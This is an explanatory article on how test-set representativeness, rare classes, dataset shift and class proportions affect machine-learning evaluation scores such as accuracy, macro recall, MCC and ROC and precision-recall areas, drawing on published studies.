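# Test-set representativeness and under-represented classes in the evaluation of machine learning models

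## What does a score on a test set tell us?

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of a model's training and use afterwards to measure its performance. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the diagnosis for an X-ray. Many models are classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories, or classes. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right. If a model gets 95% of the test cases right, the people who build or buy it expect it to get about 95% right in use.

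A test score is a good forecast of a model's performance only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet. If a test set has no photographs taken at night, or only a handful of patients with a rare disease, the score gives little or no information about how the model handles such cases, and readers can't detect the gap from the score alone. Researchers who study test-set representativeness examine how such gaps arise and how much they distort the score. Under-represented classes are a large part of the problem, because a class with few cases has little effect on an average over all cases.

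### From test cases to cases in use

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. A sufficiently flexible model can fit those examples very closely, including their accidental patterns, and still do badly on others. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this overfitting. Accuracy on the training set therefore tends to overstate how well the model will do on new examples. The remedy is to split the data, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this as the one simple trick on which the field depends.

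Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, write out the reasoning that links the test score to anything beyond the test set. Call the model f, and let D be the distribution of cases that matter. For a model in service this is the deployment distribution, the mix of cases that it meets in real use. The quantity of interest is the error on D:

L_D(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a case with input x and label y drawn at random from D

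Nobody can compute this directly, since nobody has all the cases. What a developer can compute is the error on n test cases:

L_test(f) = (number of test cases with f(x) ≠ y) / n

Suppose each test case is drawn independently at random from D. The model then gets each one wrong with probability L_D(f), so the expected test error equals the error in use. As n grows, the test error converges to that value.

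The argument holds only if the model does not depend on the test set. A developer who tries fifty models and reports the best score has used the test set to choose a model, and part of that score is luck. The test cases must also come from D, which is harder to ensure because, as Recht and colleagues point out, researchers usually have no precise definition of D.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats and trucks. Its makers took the pictures from a larger collection that other researchers had gathered by typing nouns into search engines, and they paid students to pick out the suitable ones. They gave every class the same number of images. Within the airplane class, the most common search term was "stealth bomber". If such a collection is split at random, the test cases are random draws from it, so a score on them supports a claim about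 more pictures of that kind. Whether the score also supports a claim about airplanes at an airport depends on how the collection was put together, which random splitting doesn't change.

### What the standard error measures

Even a perfectly random draw leaves room for luck. Score each test case 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, the score on a single case has variance a(1 − a), and the average of n independent scores has variance a(1 − a)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

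SE = √( a(1 − a) / n )

In practice one puts the observed accuracy in place of a. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy will contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples. With 90% accuracy on 2,000 cases, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points and the interval runs about 1.3 points each way. Recht and colleagues, who used a slightly more cautious method, got 88.6% to 91.3% for the same numbers. Four times as many cases would halve the width. (For very small counts the formula becomes unreliable, which matters for rare classes.)

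The usual standard error assumes that test questions are independent, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that questions in language-model tests often come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions, so the test provides less evidence than 9,622 independent questions would. Miller's corrected formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. These terms cancel on average if scores within a group are unrelated, and if the scores are identical, each group counts as a single observation. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into several languages. It hardly changed the standard error on RACE-H, another reading test. The same caution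 applies to several scans of one patient or neighbouring frames of one video.

The width of an interval also depends on which accuracy it estimates. Miller assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must allow for chance in which questions were included. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may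 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither quantity measures accuracy on what users actually ask unless the test questions came from users.

The formula contains only a and n, so it does not account for where the cases came from. Collecting more cases in the same lopsided way therefore shrinks the interval without correcting the error in its centre.

Surveys show this most clearly, because the true answer sometimes becomes known. The arithmetic is the same, with the share of people who say yes in place of the share of cases a model gets right. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations among American adults. One survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The simple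 formula gives a sample of that size a margin of error of at most 0.2 percentage points, but by mid-May 2021 the survey's estimate was 17 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was 4.2 points off at the same date, and its much wider intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Part of the explanation is the mix of respondents. The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and gender but not for education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Those people were also less likely to have had the vaccine. Bradley and colleagues express the damage as an exact identity:

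error of the estimate = ρ × √( (N − n) / n ) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample and σ the spread of the answers in the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ can greatly increase the error. With a population of 250 million, a sample of 250,000 and a correlation of just 0.01, the squared error is about σ²/10, which is what one would expect from a simple random sample of ten people. In April 2021 the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses was about as accurate as a random sample of two.

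For a test set, the corresponding correlation is between whether a case is included and whether the model gets it right. Clear photographs are easier to label than blurred ones, and probably easier to classify too. If the makers of a test set discard the blurred ones, the correlation is positive and the score is too high, no matter how many clear photographs they collect.

### The meanings of "representative"

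The advice that a test set should be representative is ambiguous, because the word has no single meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute back to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could serve as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers distinguishing six meanings the word had since acquired. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, looked for these meanings in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. A paper could count under more than one meaning.

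| Meaning | What the claim amounts to | Papers out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Acclaim | Praise for the data, without a reason | 12 |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing in the collection favoured some cases over others | 48 |
| Miniature | The sample has the same proportions as the population | 25 |
| Typical or ideal case | A single case stands for its group | 18 |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of case appears, whatever its share | 93 |
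| Reference to a method | The word points to a sampling procedure that the authors describe | 138 |

Most of the papers that discussed selective forces admitted that they were present, for instance because the volunteers were all students at one university. The sampling argument requires the test set to be a miniature, at least up to chance, meaning that its mix of cases must match the mix in use. Most dataset makers were describing something else, since 93 papers appealed to coverage and 25 to the miniature.

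No sample can match the population in every respect. A sample that matches on age may fail to match on income, and one that matches on both separately may still have the wrong proportion of poor old people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It worked for one attribute at a time, but balancing race and gender together made some groups too small.

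Statisticians got around this by focusing on how a sample is drawn rather than on the sample itself. According to Chasalow and Levy, the decisive step was a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who doubted that a representative sample could be defined but thought that a representative method could. The method must give every member of the population a known chance of selection. A particular sample may still be lopsided, but statisticians can calculate the size of that risk, even for properties that nobody thought to measure. They can't do so for a hand-picked sample, however well it matches the population on the properties its maker checked.

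### Random samples and coverage samples

A simple random sample of the cases in use is the right way to estimate an average, such as overall accuracy, but it contains too few rare cases to study them well. If a class makes up 1% of cases, 1,000 random draws will contain about ten examples of it, and a model could fail on all of them while losing only about one percentage point of accuracy.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, consider a hypothetical system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese, intended for use wherever the language is spoken. A random sample of Portuguese social media posts would be overwhelmingly Brazilian. It would contain few posts from Angola or Mozambique, and too few examples of the differences between varieties of Portuguese. For example, an ordinary word for a queue in Portugal is a slur in Brazil. The developers could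 report an excellent score without knowing whether the system works in Mozambique. Bergman and colleagues conclude that the amount of test material from each community need not be proportional to the community's size.

A sample built on that principle is a coverage sample. It holds every relevant kind of case, with enough of each to measure performance on it. The price is that one can no longer read off how common each kind is. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured both sides of the bargain on census records of working people in California, of whom 0.9% were Native American. From about 156,500 records they drew samples of about 31,300. One was a miniature with the population's proportions of age, sex and race; it would have held some 280 Native Americans. Another favoured unusual records, and its racial mix was a good deal more even. But its distribution of weekly working hours had moved far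 from the population's, by 3.7 on a standard measure of distance, against 0.07 for the miniature. (They used the samples to train models rather than to test them, though the distances describe the samples themselves and hold for either use.)

The overall accuracy on a coverage sample is the accuracy the model would have if rare cases were as common in the world as the evaluator made them in the sample. The accuracy on each kind of case is still usable, provided the cases of that kind were drawn fairly. An evaluator who wants to estimate both overall accuracy and accuracy on rare cases has to either draw two samples or oversample the rare kinds at known rates and correct for the oversampling when computing the average.

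### How the cases can change

A test set that matched the deployment distribution when it was collected may not match it later, or elsewhere. Such a difference is called dataset shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used different names for the same thing and the same name for different things, and proposed standard definitions. Their definitions compare a model's training data with the data it receives in deployment, which they call the test stage, but also apply to differences between a test set and deployment data. Five kinds of shift matter for what follows, and the standard definitions cover the first three.

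- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: the mix of inputs differs, while the relation of input to label stays the same. A camera system tested in summer meets snow, but a stop sign is still a stop sign.
- Changed class shares, or prior probability shift: some classes become more or less common, while the cases within each class look as they did. In an epidemic many more patients have the disease, with the same symptoms as before.
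- Changed relation of input to label, or concept shift: the same input now calls for a different label. A message that was acceptable last year breaks this year's rules.
- Changed subgroup mix: the groups within a class appear in new proportions, as when airliners replace stealth bombers among the airplanes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines something close to this as "local" covariate shift, which affects only some regions of the population.
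- New classes: cases arrive that belong to none of the classes in the test set. The test set then contains no evidence at all about how the model treats them.

The inputs and their relation to the labels can also change at the same time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues remark that such shifts are rarer, and they considered them impossible to solve.

These distinctions matter because a shift can change some scores and leave others the same. If only the proportions of the classes differ between the test set and use, the model's recall on each class (the fraction of that class's cases it finds) should stay the same, but its accuracy will generally change, because accuracy is the average of those recalls weighted by the class proportions.

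### An example with three classes

In a hypothetical example, a classifier sorts cases into classes A, B and C, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000 labelled cases.

| Class | Test cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 98% |
| B | 90 | 80% |
| C | 10 | 30% |

The classifier is very good on the common class and poor on the rare one, where it finds three cases out of ten. How to read the middle column depends on where the cases came from. If they were drawn at random from the deployment distribution, the counts are estimates of how common each class is, and about nine in ten cases in use will belong to A. If the evaluator took whatever labelled cases were available, and only ten happened to be of class C, we cannot infer from the counts how often C occurs in use. Any score averaged over all 1,000 cases then depends on how many cases of each class happened to be available.

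## How do classes and conditions go missing from test sets?

The test set in the three-class example had ten cases of class C. Other test sets have no cases of some class, or none from some condition, such as a season or a make of scanner. Knowing the cause of a gap helps, because collecting more cases in the same way closes only some gaps.

### Splitting a convenience collection

A convenience collection contains whatever cases were easy to get, and splitting it randomly leaves the same gaps in the training and test sets. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) gives the example of photographs all taken on one sunny day. A model may come to rely on the sunshine, but its test score will not drop because the test photographs are sunny too. The same problem arises when all the data come from a single piece of equipment.

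In 2022 a group of researchers collected skin pictures from Google and stock-photo sites, of which 43 were labelled monkeypox, 47 chickenpox, 17 measles and 54 normal. They reported 97% accuracy at telling monkeypox from chickenpox and 88% at telling monkeypox from everything else. Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023), in *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, covered the blisters and rashes with rectangles, trained the same type of network on what was left, and still got 94% and 91% on the same two tasks. The network must have been using something other than the disease, perhaps the background or the framing, which worked on the validation pictures because they came from the same collection. The collection also had no record of age or skin colour, so nobody could check which groups of patients were missing.

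Developers can split a collection class by class, so that each class has the same share in both parts. This prevents an unlucky split. It can't supply a class that the collection never had, and it does nothing for conditions that nobody recorded or for subgroups that the labels are too coarse to show. (Many language-model benchmarks are convenience collections too, since exam questions with answer keys are easy to find.)

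### Chance

Even a properly random sample can miss a rare class. If the class makes up a share p of all cases, each independent draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so for n draws:

P(class absent) = (1 − p)^n

A random test set of 500 cases has about an 8% chance of containing no examples of a class that makes up 0.5% of all cases, even though it would contain two or three on average. To get this risk below 5%, the evaluator needs roughly 3/p cases, where p is the class's share, which here means 600. The risk of missing at least one class is much larger when there are many rare classes. Twenty classes with a share of 0.5% each make up a tenth of all cases, and a random test set of 500 will miss at least one of them about four times in five.

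A test set is more likely to miss a condition when its cases are grouped. Suppose the 500 cases are five scans from each of 100 patients, and 0.5% of patients have the condition. The exponent is now 100 rather than 500, and the chance of missing the condition rises to 61%.

These gaps shrink at a known rate as n grows, and statisticians can estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the kinds of case that a sample has missed. In practice, chance and selection often occur together. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* shows that chance alone can produce scores that are too high in studies with few patients. The problem appeared when the researchers drew small samples at random, and even with dummy classifiers that ignored the patients' data. Another explanation is that small studies recruit at one site, under strict criteria,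 and end up with patients who are unusually alike.

### Choosing the clear cases

The makers of a test set may leave out borderline cases, which are hard to label. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a criticism by Bone and colleagues of an autism prediction study that excluded borderline cases. The study made claims about the general population, but its score was probably too high for that population because borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose.

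Medical researchers call it spectrum bias when a test set covers only part of the range from healthy to severely ill. In the extreme case, the test set contains only patients who clearly have the disease and healthy volunteers. Suppose a model finds 95% of advanced cases but only 60% of early ones. Its recall is 95% on a test set with only advanced cases, but 77.5% in a clinic where half of the patients with the disease are at an early stage. Using only healthy volunteers as the other class also understates false alarms. The model may raise a false alarm for 2% of healthy volunteers but for 20% of people with a similar-looking illness, and a clinic sees far more of the second group.

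In this example, recall changes because the cases within each class differ from those in the clinic, although both classes have enough cases and may even appear in the right proportions.

### Cases that disappear from the records

Sometimes cases go missing without anyone deciding to exclude them. For example, small firms that go bankrupt may vanish from business records that still include the survivors. In *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026) study this pattern, in which the rarer class is under-recorded more heavily in some regions of the data than in others.

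Let π₁(x) be the probability that a minority case with features x gets into the data, and π₀(x) the same for a majority case. Bayes' rule then gives:

observed odds of the minority class at x = (π₁(x) / π₀(x)) × true odds at x

If the ratio between the two classes' recording rates is the same everywhere, all the odds shift by one factor, and standard corrections for unequal classes can fix this. If the ratio varies, the data are misleading about where the minority class occurs. Suppose one small firm fails for every four that survive, and one large firm fails for every nine that survive. If the records omit nine-tenths of the failed small firms but include all other firms, the odds of failure for small firms appear to be 1 to 40, and small firms look safer than large ones. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the ratio can't be separated from the true odds using the recorded data alone. Detecting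 the problem requires outside knowledge of how the data came about.

They created the problem on purpose in eight tabular datasets with roughly balanced classes. They put aside an untouched test set from each dataset and thinned one class in the remaining training data. They picked a feature at random, sorted the cases of that class by its value, and worked up from the lowest, giving each case they reached an 80 to 90% chance of deletion. They did this in stages until 95% of the class was gone. Cases with low values were the most likely to be deleted, though a few could remain.

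They then trained five types of classifier and scored them on the untouched test sets with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The average F1 was 95.2 out of 100 with the full training data and 33.6 after the thinning. The best of sixteen other methods for correcting class imbalance raised it to 57.1. Their own method, which divides the data into regions and trains a classifier for each, raised it to 67.8.

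In a second experiment, Hosseininasab and Shugan removed 85% of the minority class and drew the hold-out sets from the damaged data, as a developer unaware of the damage would. These sets could overstate performance. They also favoured models that closely fitted the surviving minority cases over models that did better on the whole population. The main experiment suggests why. In regions where few minority cases had been removed, models trained on the damaged data without any correction outscored even models trained on the complete data, because they had in effect specialised in those regions. A damaged hold-out set contains few minority cases from anywhere else.

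The deletions were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. The damaged hold-out sets also had a smaller share of minority cases, which affects F1, so some of the change in ranking may be due to the class mix rather than the missing region. And when Hosseininasab and Shugan removed cases from the class at random instead, established methods did slightly better than theirs. Still, a developer with a hold-out set damaged in this way could choose the worse model because it had the better test score.

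### Later, or somewhere else

Dataset shift can open gaps in a test set that was complete when collected. No collection of chest X-rays from 2018 includes a patient with COVID-19. Random splitting also makes slower changes hard to see, because the test cases come from the same months as the training cases. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, cite research on computer system operations in which a random split gave misleadingly better scores than a split by date, which trained the model only on earlier data.

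Test sets can also miss conditions when all their data come from one place. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Zech and colleagues in which models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did not generalize to X-rays from another, because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. A developer with data only from the first hospital could have tested on any number of its images without discovering this.

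### Crowding by near-duplicates

A test set can include every kind of case and still give some of them almost no weight. Chemists developing drugs make many slight variants of one promising molecule, so public databases fill up with families of nearly identical compounds. In *Overrepresentation Bias Leads to Performance Overestimation in Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Prediction Models*, Ferri and García-Gómez (2026) measured how this affects models that predict whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain.

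Merging five databases and removing true duplicates left 7,845 distinct compounds. A compound's fingerprint is a coded list of the small structures it contains, and two compounds counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints were identical or almost identical. One test set was an ordinary random sample. Another excluded near-duplicates within the test set and nearly all compounds that closely resembled a training compound. Both test sets had the same size and class proportions.

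Ferri and García-Gómez tried 33 combinations of model, input format and training set. Their main score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen compound that gets through higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

| Test set | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.885 | 0.958 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.786 | 0.867 |

On either test set, the best and worst combinations scored 0.07 to 0.08 apart. Moving from the random test set to the filtered one lowered each combination's score by 0.07 to 0.14, so the choice of test set mattered at least as much as the choice of model, and usually more. On average, the random test set inflated AUC by 13.3% and macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) by 16.4%. Removing near-duplicates from the training set made little difference, although it shrank that set by more than a third.

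The score is inflated partly because large families of compounds have too much weight, and partly because a model can answer correctly for a compound from memory if its training data included a nearly identical one. The filter removes both effects, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The filtered score also isn't the right one for every purpose. A chemist refining a known molecule will use the model on close variants of it. One looking for new types of drug will use it on molecules whose core structures are absent from the training data, and when Ferri and García-Gómez split the data that way, AUC was only 0.70 to 0.82.

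### Is a gap in the test set a form of leakage?

Leakage usually means that a model gets information in training that it would not have in use. The standard example is a training set that contains copies of test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. They also count as leakage any test set "not drawn from the distribution of scientific interest". This type covers test data older than the training data, test cases that depend on training cases (two scans of one patient, for example), and sampling bias, such as testing in one region and making claims about another.

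They acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because it has the same cause as the other types, a spurious correlation between the inputs and the outcome, and the same effect, a score that is too high. Apicella and colleagues disagree. They argue that an unrepresentative test set biases the evaluation without passing any knowledge from the test data into training, and that leakage is only one possible source of bias.

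Apicella and colleagues have the stronger argument. The shared cause is plausible for the pneumonia models, which may have relied on quirks of one hospital's images. It doesn't fit the autism study, where leaving out borderline cases made the test easier without creating a false correlation. The shared effect isn't guaranteed either, since a test set with too many hard cases gives a score that is too low. The remedies also differ, because a developer can often fix leakage in the narrow sense by splitting the same data more carefully, but a new split can't add patients who were never recruited. The broad label does have one merit, since it leads readers to distrust the score as much as they would if the test cases had been in the training set.

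Kapoor and Narayanan later helped to write *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of 32 items that scientists should report when they use machine learning. It covers leakage in its own module and representativeness under data quality, where researchers must justify why their data source represents the population they make claims about.

### How often papers describe their sampling

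To make that argument, a paper has to name the population and explain how cases got into the sample. An appendix to *REFORMS* gathers earlier reviews of how often papers do so, including those by Lundberg, Tooth, Navarro, Bozkurt and their colleagues.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Literature | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population, clearly enough to identify it | 9 of 32 | Sociology, 2018 | Lundberg and colleagues |
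| Target population | 33 of 49 | Long-term studies of stroke, 1999–2003 | Tooth and colleagues |
| List or group from which the sample came | 41 of 49 | Same | Tooth and colleagues |
| Possible bias in who entered the sample | 14 of 49 | Same | Tooth and colleagues |
| Eligibility criteria | 105 of 152 | Machine learning models for clinical prediction, 2018–2019 | Navarro and colleagues |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 36% of 164 | Machine learning on electronic health records | Bozkurt and colleagues |

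The sociology and stroke papers mostly used traditional statistics, and the appendix doesn't claim to be a complete survey, so these figures are only a rough guide to machine learning as a whole. They suggest that researchers are better at reporting where their data came from than who is missing from it. Navarro and colleagues found that 98% of the papers they reviewed followed the guidelines for reporting the data source, while 69% gave eligibility criteria. Of the 47 stroke studies to which the question applied, only one compared people who agreed to take part with people who refused.

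Exclusions are the hardest thing to find out about. Porzsolt and colleagues looked at 100 medical publications on quality of life. Seventy-five stated who was included, and six of those also stated who was excluded.

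## How does the mix of classes change the reported score?

Because accuracy weights the recall on each class by that class's share of the cases, a new mix can change the score of an unchanged model. Write p_i for the share of class i and R_i for the model's recall on it. For K classes:

accuracy = p_1 R_1 + p_2 R_2 + … + p_K R_K

In the three-class example, where classes A, B and C had 900, 90 and 10 test cases, the formula gives:

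0.90 × 98% + 0.09 × 80% + 0.01 × 30% = 95.7%

If the model had missed all ten cases of class C, accuracy would still have been 95.4%.

Now suppose that the model goes into use somewhere with 60% of cases in A, 20% in B and 20% in C. The model is the same and so are its recalls, but its accuracy is now:

0.60 × 98% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.20 × 30% = 80.8%

Accuracy falls by 0.68 points for each percentage point of the test set that shifts from class A to class C, because the model's recall is 68 points lower on C than on A. Depending on the mix, its accuracy can be anywhere from 30% to 98%. If a model had the same recall on every class, the mix would not affect its accuracy.

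### Giving every class the same weight

The usual response to unequal class sizes is a macro average, the plain mean of the scores for each class. In the example, macro-averaged recall is (98 + 80 + 30) / 3 = 69.3%. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that macro-averaged recall is the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common. It is also the chance that the model is right about a random case from a randomly chosen class.

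Macro recall is far more sensitive to class C than accuracy is. One more correct answer among the ten C cases would raise accuracy by 0.1 points and macro recall by 3.3 points. Recall on class C makes up a third of the weight in the macro score, but it is uncertain because it is estimated from only ten cases.

A macro average also doesn't show when a class is missing from the test set. If the test set had contained no cases of class C, accuracy would have been 96.4% and macro recall 89.0%. Both scores would be higher because the test would be easier, with macro recall rising by almost 20 points.

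The choice between the two averages can decide which model wins. Opitz re-examined a 2017 task from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, in which systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall.

| System | Recall, first class | Recall, second class | Recall, third class | Macro recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
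| One of two joint winners | 87.8% | 51.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| Fifth place | 69.8% | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The joint winner is 18 points better than the fifth-placed system on the first class and 12.6 points worse on the second. It scores higher when the classes count equally, but the fifth-placed system was right on more of the tweets in the test set. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of tweets, and a user who expects few tweets of the first class should prefer the fifth-placed system.

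Most benchmarks don't give readers the figures to make such a comparison. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) reviewed 2,298 benchmark datasets in an online repository of results. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported for 38% of the datasets, and for 83% of those it was the only type of measure reported.

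### The same test at two prevalences

With two classes, one is usually called positive (the disease, the fraud, the spam) and the other negative. Recall then normally means recall on the positive class. Specificity is recall on the negative class, the share of negative cases that the model labels negative. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

For example, a test with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% could be applied to two sets of 10,000 cases, one in which half the cases are positive and one in which 1% are.

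| | 50% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Positives found | 4,500 | 90 |
| Negatives wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Negatives correctly left alone | 4,750 | 9,405 |

In the first population, nearly all the flagged cases are positive. In the second, false alarms outnumber true finds by more than five to one, because 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, follows from the prevalence π, the recall r and the specificity s:

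precision = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)(1 − s) )

It falls from 94.7% to 15.4%. Several common measures use precision or something like it, and they fall too.

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and the true labels, with positive coded as 1 and negative as 0. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the truth.
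- Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). Here "chance" is the accuracy to expect from predictions made in the same proportions but without regard to the case.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It is another name for macro recall.

| Measure | 50% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
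| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises slightly, while precision falls sharply. Even so, 95% accuracy is poor in the second population, where labeling every case negative would give 99%.

The same model could get an MCC of 0.36 in one paper and 0.85 in another if their test sets had different class proportions, even though MCC has a reputation as a good measure for unequal classes and does expose that useless rule. Opitz checked the common measures for what he calls prevalence invariance, which means that the score stays the same when the class sizes change but the pattern of errors within each class does not. Among the standard measures he analysed, which included macro precision, macro F1, kappa and MCC, only macro recall had this property.

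Researchers often build medical test sets with about as many sick as healthy cases. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) describes a collection of 679 lung nodules, 357 malignant and 322 benign. A simple neural network classified about 75% of them correctly, with similar error rates for the two classes. Since the two recalls are about equal, accuracy would stay near 75% at any prevalence, but precision would change. By the formula above, precision is about 77% in the collection and would be about 3% in a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant. About one in four of the people screened would have to come back for further examination.

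### Scores that cover every threshold

Most classifiers produce a number for each case, such as an estimated probability, and flag the case if the number exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold finds more positives but also raises more false alarms. All the measures so far describe the model at one threshold, and developers often choose the threshold that gives the best score.

The class mix can affect the model itself as well as its score when the score is used to choose the model's threshold. In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping groups and picked the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With 30% positives, that threshold gave a recall of 77%. When they reduced the positives to 1% without changing what either group looked like, the threshold with the highest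 MCC gave a recall of 32%. Versions of the F-score behaved similarly. Holzmann and Klar regard this as a defect and propose modified measures. With their modified MCC, recall at 1% positives was between 64% and 70%, depending on a user-chosen setting.

Whether the change in threshold is a defect depends on how much harm a missed case does. If 1% of cases really are positive, only about 7% of flagged cases would be positive at the old threshold, against about 35% at the new one, and someone who has to deal with every false alarm might prefer the new one. If the 1% is an accident of how the data were collected, the developer has given up more than half of the recall for no reason.

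Two popular measures do not require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is the AUC used in the blood–brain barrier study. This area only compares random positives with random negatives, so prevalence does not affect it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it does depend on prevalence. For a model that ranks cases at random, the ROC area is about 0.5 whatever the class mix, while the precision-recall area is about equal to the share of positives.

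The area under the ROC curve doesn't show how many false positives come with each true positive. When negatives are very numerous, even a large number of false positives is a small false positive rate, so the ROC area can look excellent. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) raise this common objection in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* and consider the precision-recall curve more informative for rare classes.

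McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve for comparing models whenever one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

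Their own argument starts from two formulas. Place a threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and average over those thresholds:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (false positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

The share of negatives is the same for every model tested on the same data, so it can't favour one model over another. The two measures differ because only one divides by the share of cases flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so this measure gives much more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

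Suppose a model ranks ten cases, two of them positive, and puts the positives second and tenth. Swapping the first and second cases, or the ninth and tenth, would correct one mistake and raise the ROC area from 0.44 to 0.50. The precision-recall area (computed as the average of the precision at each positive) would rise from 0.35 to 0.60 with the swap at the top, but only to 0.36 with the swap at the bottom.

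The choice between the precision-recall area and the ROC area depends on which mistakes matter most. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when the top of the list matters most, as it does for a chemist who can test only the twenty most promising molecules. In cancer screening, the most harmful mistakes are low scores for patients who have cancer. The precision-recall area gives those mistakes the least weight, so McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for screening, even though cancer is rare.

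They also prove that the precision-recall area can favour one group of people over another. If positives are rare enough in one group, and the model's probabilities for that group are accurate, the correction that most improves the area will be entirely in the other group. They simulated model selection with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. At each step they generated fifteen small random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area worsened it in the group with 1%. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew as the prevalences moved apart.

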